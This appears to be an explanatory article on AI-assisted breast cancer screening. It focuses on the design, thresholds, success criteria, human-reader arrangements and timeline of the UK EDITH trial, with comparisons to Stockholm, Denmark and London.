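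Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, which ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial, uses AI as a reader for all its screening images. One radiologist and the AI judge the images independently, according to Capio S:t Görans Sjukhus' *AI ska hjälpa till att hitta bröstcancer*, and at least two radiologists discuss every case that either of them flags. Recalling a woman therefore requires two humans to agree, but one can clear her if the AI doesn't flag her images either. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital has used AI support since June 2023.

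### Who sets the threshold and who checks it

In the London live test, the research team set the AI's operating point and later raised it. In Denmark, the screening programme first counted scores below 36 as low, then raised this limit on 3 May 2022, which gave more women a single human reader. The software has also changed since the region's simulation, from Transpara version 1.7 to 2.1, and a new version can change what a given score means.

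The Stockholm hospital tested its AI on its own images and equipment before putting it into use. Karolinska Institutet advises other hospitals to do the same and to keep monitoring the AI afterwards. In Italy, Paola Mantellini, who coordinates the National Screening Observatory, has also asked health professionals to measure AI's accuracy locally.

The NHS already has a detailed system for monitoring human readers. Each year, readers compare their recall and cancer detection rates with national averages, and a local director of breast screening reviews the results. The same system could cover an AI, but yearly checks would be too slow to catch drift like that in London.

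The guidance also suggests that services review their interval cancers if their recall rate is below 2%. This might reveal that an AI's scores had drifted downwards, but a service that normally recalls 4% would not reach that threshold until its recall rate had halved.

One of EDITH's objectives is to develop a way of monitoring AI for a national rollout. Its registry entry does not specify who will set the thresholds during the trial or who may change them. Each centre could need three thresholds: one for the AI as second reader, one to separate low from high risk in triage, and one for very high scores.

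### How EDITH works

EDITH stands for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Women take part unless they opt out. The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all women screened at a centre on the same day go into the same group:

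- **Double reading:** two people read the images, as now.
- **AI as second reader:** one person reads the images first, then the AI looks for cancers that this reader may have missed.
- **Triage:** the AI goes first. One person reads the images if it rates cancer as unlikely, and two if it rates cancer as likely. The readers can see the AI's assessment.

Disagreements go to arbitration. In the triage group, every case with a very high AI score also goes to arbitration, even if both readers would clear the woman. This is a weaker version of Warren and colleagues' proposal to let very high scores bypass the arbitrators, because the arbitrators review these cases and can still overrule the AI.

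The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre, which uses it in both AI groups. The centres will differ in their readers, the women they screen and their X-ray machines, so their results would be a poor basis for ranking the products. The researchers therefore plan to run the competing products on mammograms from the trial when it is near its end. This will show how accurate each product is alone, but not how arbitrators would have responded to its warnings.

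If the AI cannot read a woman's images, two people read them, but she still counts in her assigned group. The results will therefore show what a service could expect from the whole arrangement, including cases the AI cannot read.

### What would count as success

The trial compares each AI group with double reading. The researchers want each AI group to detect at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, a target they took from MASAI. They must also show that the AI groups have no more than two additional recalls per 1,000.

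EDITH's detection target is far stricter than the non-inferiority tests in earlier British studies. The AI arrangement in the London arbitration study passed its non-inferiority test with a gain of only 0.2 cancers detected per 1,000, which would miss the EDITH target.

The registry entry is unclear about how large a gain the trial must show. It describes a superiority test, which normally means showing a difference greater than zero. But it defines the hypothesis the trial must reject as a difference of less than one cancer per 1,000.

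With 220,000 women in each group and about eight cancers per 1,000, chance makes the measured difference uncertain by roughly 0.5 per 1,000 in either direction. A measured gain of 1.0 per 1,000 would be clearly above zero, but a gain would have to reach about 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 in MASAI, to be clearly above 1.0. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because women screened on the same day may resemble each other.

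The recall limit is also stricter than it looks. If about 4% of women are recalled under double reading, the uncertainty is roughly 1.2 recalls per 1,000 women, so the measured increase would have to stay below about 0.8 per 1,000 for the researchers to rule out an increase of more than two per 1,000.

Two additional recalls per 1,000 women would use only part of the time AI saves. Vejborg estimates that the clinic examination after a recall takes as long as 30 to 50 single readings, so two examinations would take as long as 60 to 100 readings. Replacing the second reader saves about 930 readings per 1,000 women on Kelly's figures, before subtracting the extra arbitration.

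A service might still want AI that missed the detection target. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, Hannah Maybour of the charity Breast Cancer Now said AI could ease pressure on staff if it proved as safe and effective as the current process. EDITH will also measure costs and workload, so the NHS may have to decide whether equal detection with fewer readings is enough.

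### One human or two

According to the registry entry, at least one human expert will look at all images in every group, "with final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the trial's design. The table shows how many people would judge a woman's images before she gets her result.

| Group | Opinions | People who judge the images |
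|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Both readers clear her | 2 |
| AI as second reader | The reader and the AI clear her | 1 |
| AI as second reader | The reader and the AI disagree | 2 or more |
| AI as second reader | The reader and the AI want a recall | 1, or more if the centre arbitrates all recalls |
| Triage, low score | The reader clears her | 1 |
| Triage, high score | Both readers clear her | 2 |
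| Triage, very high score | Any | Usually 3 or more |

Most women in the AI groups would therefore get a clear result from one person. In the second-reader group, this would be roughly 180,000 of the 220,000 women, assuming that the reader and the AI agree on a clear result as often as they did in London and that the AI cannot process about 7% of examinations.

The statement could be true if "decisions about cancer detection" means only decisions to recall. Centres would then have to arbitrate every recall on which one reader and the AI agreed, and the entry does not specify that they do. But clearing a woman is also a decision about cancer, and clearing her by mistake can leave a cancer undetected for years.

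NHS England says that a specialist will see every scan and that the trial will test whether one specialist is enough for most images. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, said that all clinical decisions would remain with NHS staff, which is also compatible with a single human reader.

### What the trial will record about disagreement and skill

EDITH will record how many women need arbitration in each group, so it should give the first large randomised comparison of this workload in Britain. The listed outcomes do not include how often arbitrators overrule the AI or a human reader. If the researchers keep every opinion, they could calculate this and then use later diagnoses to see which overruled warnings were right.

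They also plan to study how readers behave and perform, taking into account the AI product, its threshold, the length of each batch of images, the time readers spend, and their experience and reading volume. This could show whether people read less carefully when their partner is an AI. The outcomes do not include readers' ability to work without AI after years of using it.

Every centre in the trial has days with ordinary double reading, so its readers will regularly judge images without AI. As a rough check, researchers could compare the readers' first readings on those days at the start and end of the trial.

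But the main results could hide a loss of skill. If performance declined on the days without AI, the AI groups would look better by comparison, a problem Budzyń and colleagues warned about in colonoscopy trials. To detect such a loss, the researchers would need to compare their centres with others that do not use AI.

The trial will also reduce reading volume less than a permanent change would. If both AI arrangements cut readings by about 45% and a third of women still have two human readers, the total falls by only 30%. Someone who used to read 6,000 examinations a year would read about 4,200, still above the English minimum of 4,000 screening cases. Finding no loss of skill at that level would not show that readers could safely drop to 3,240.

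The main analysis will take place before the number of interval cancers (those that appear between screens) is known. The final analysis will take place after women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. The NHS may therefore face pressure to act on higher detection rates before it knows whether interval cancers have fallen.

### A late start and the radiologists' response

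Recruitment began in November 2026, and Cambridge University Hospitals was the first site to open. Eastern Eye's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* dates the launch to 23 November 2026. The registry gives 1 May 2026 as the date of first enrolment, but the entry was last updated in November 2025, so that date was a plan. An early report, pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny*, gave April 2025 as the expected date of the first invitations.

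The later start delays the trial's results. The trial's registry entry listed November 2028 as the end of enrolment, but NHS England now expects recruitment to take three years, until about the end of 2029. Three years of follow-up for the last women enrolled would then end in late 2032.

NHS England hopes that a successful trial could free "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists" to see more patients. Kelly's figures suggest the working time saved would equal only eight to 20 full-time posts across the UK, though hundreds of people might each save a little time.

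The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment. Its president, Stephen Harden, said in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the research could show how AI can safely act as a "second pair of eyes" and that the trial had real potential to free up radiologists' time. His predecessor, Katharine Halliday, was more guarded in the college's *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, warning of major risks and calling expert clinical oversight essential.

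Harden repeated the College's warning that the trial would be no quick fix for the shortage of radiologists, and the trial's timetable supports him. The retirements the College forecasts among breast radiologists are expected by 2030, only months after EDITH is due to finish recruiting women. Services will therefore have to replace many of the retiring radiologists before knowing whether AI can do part of the work.
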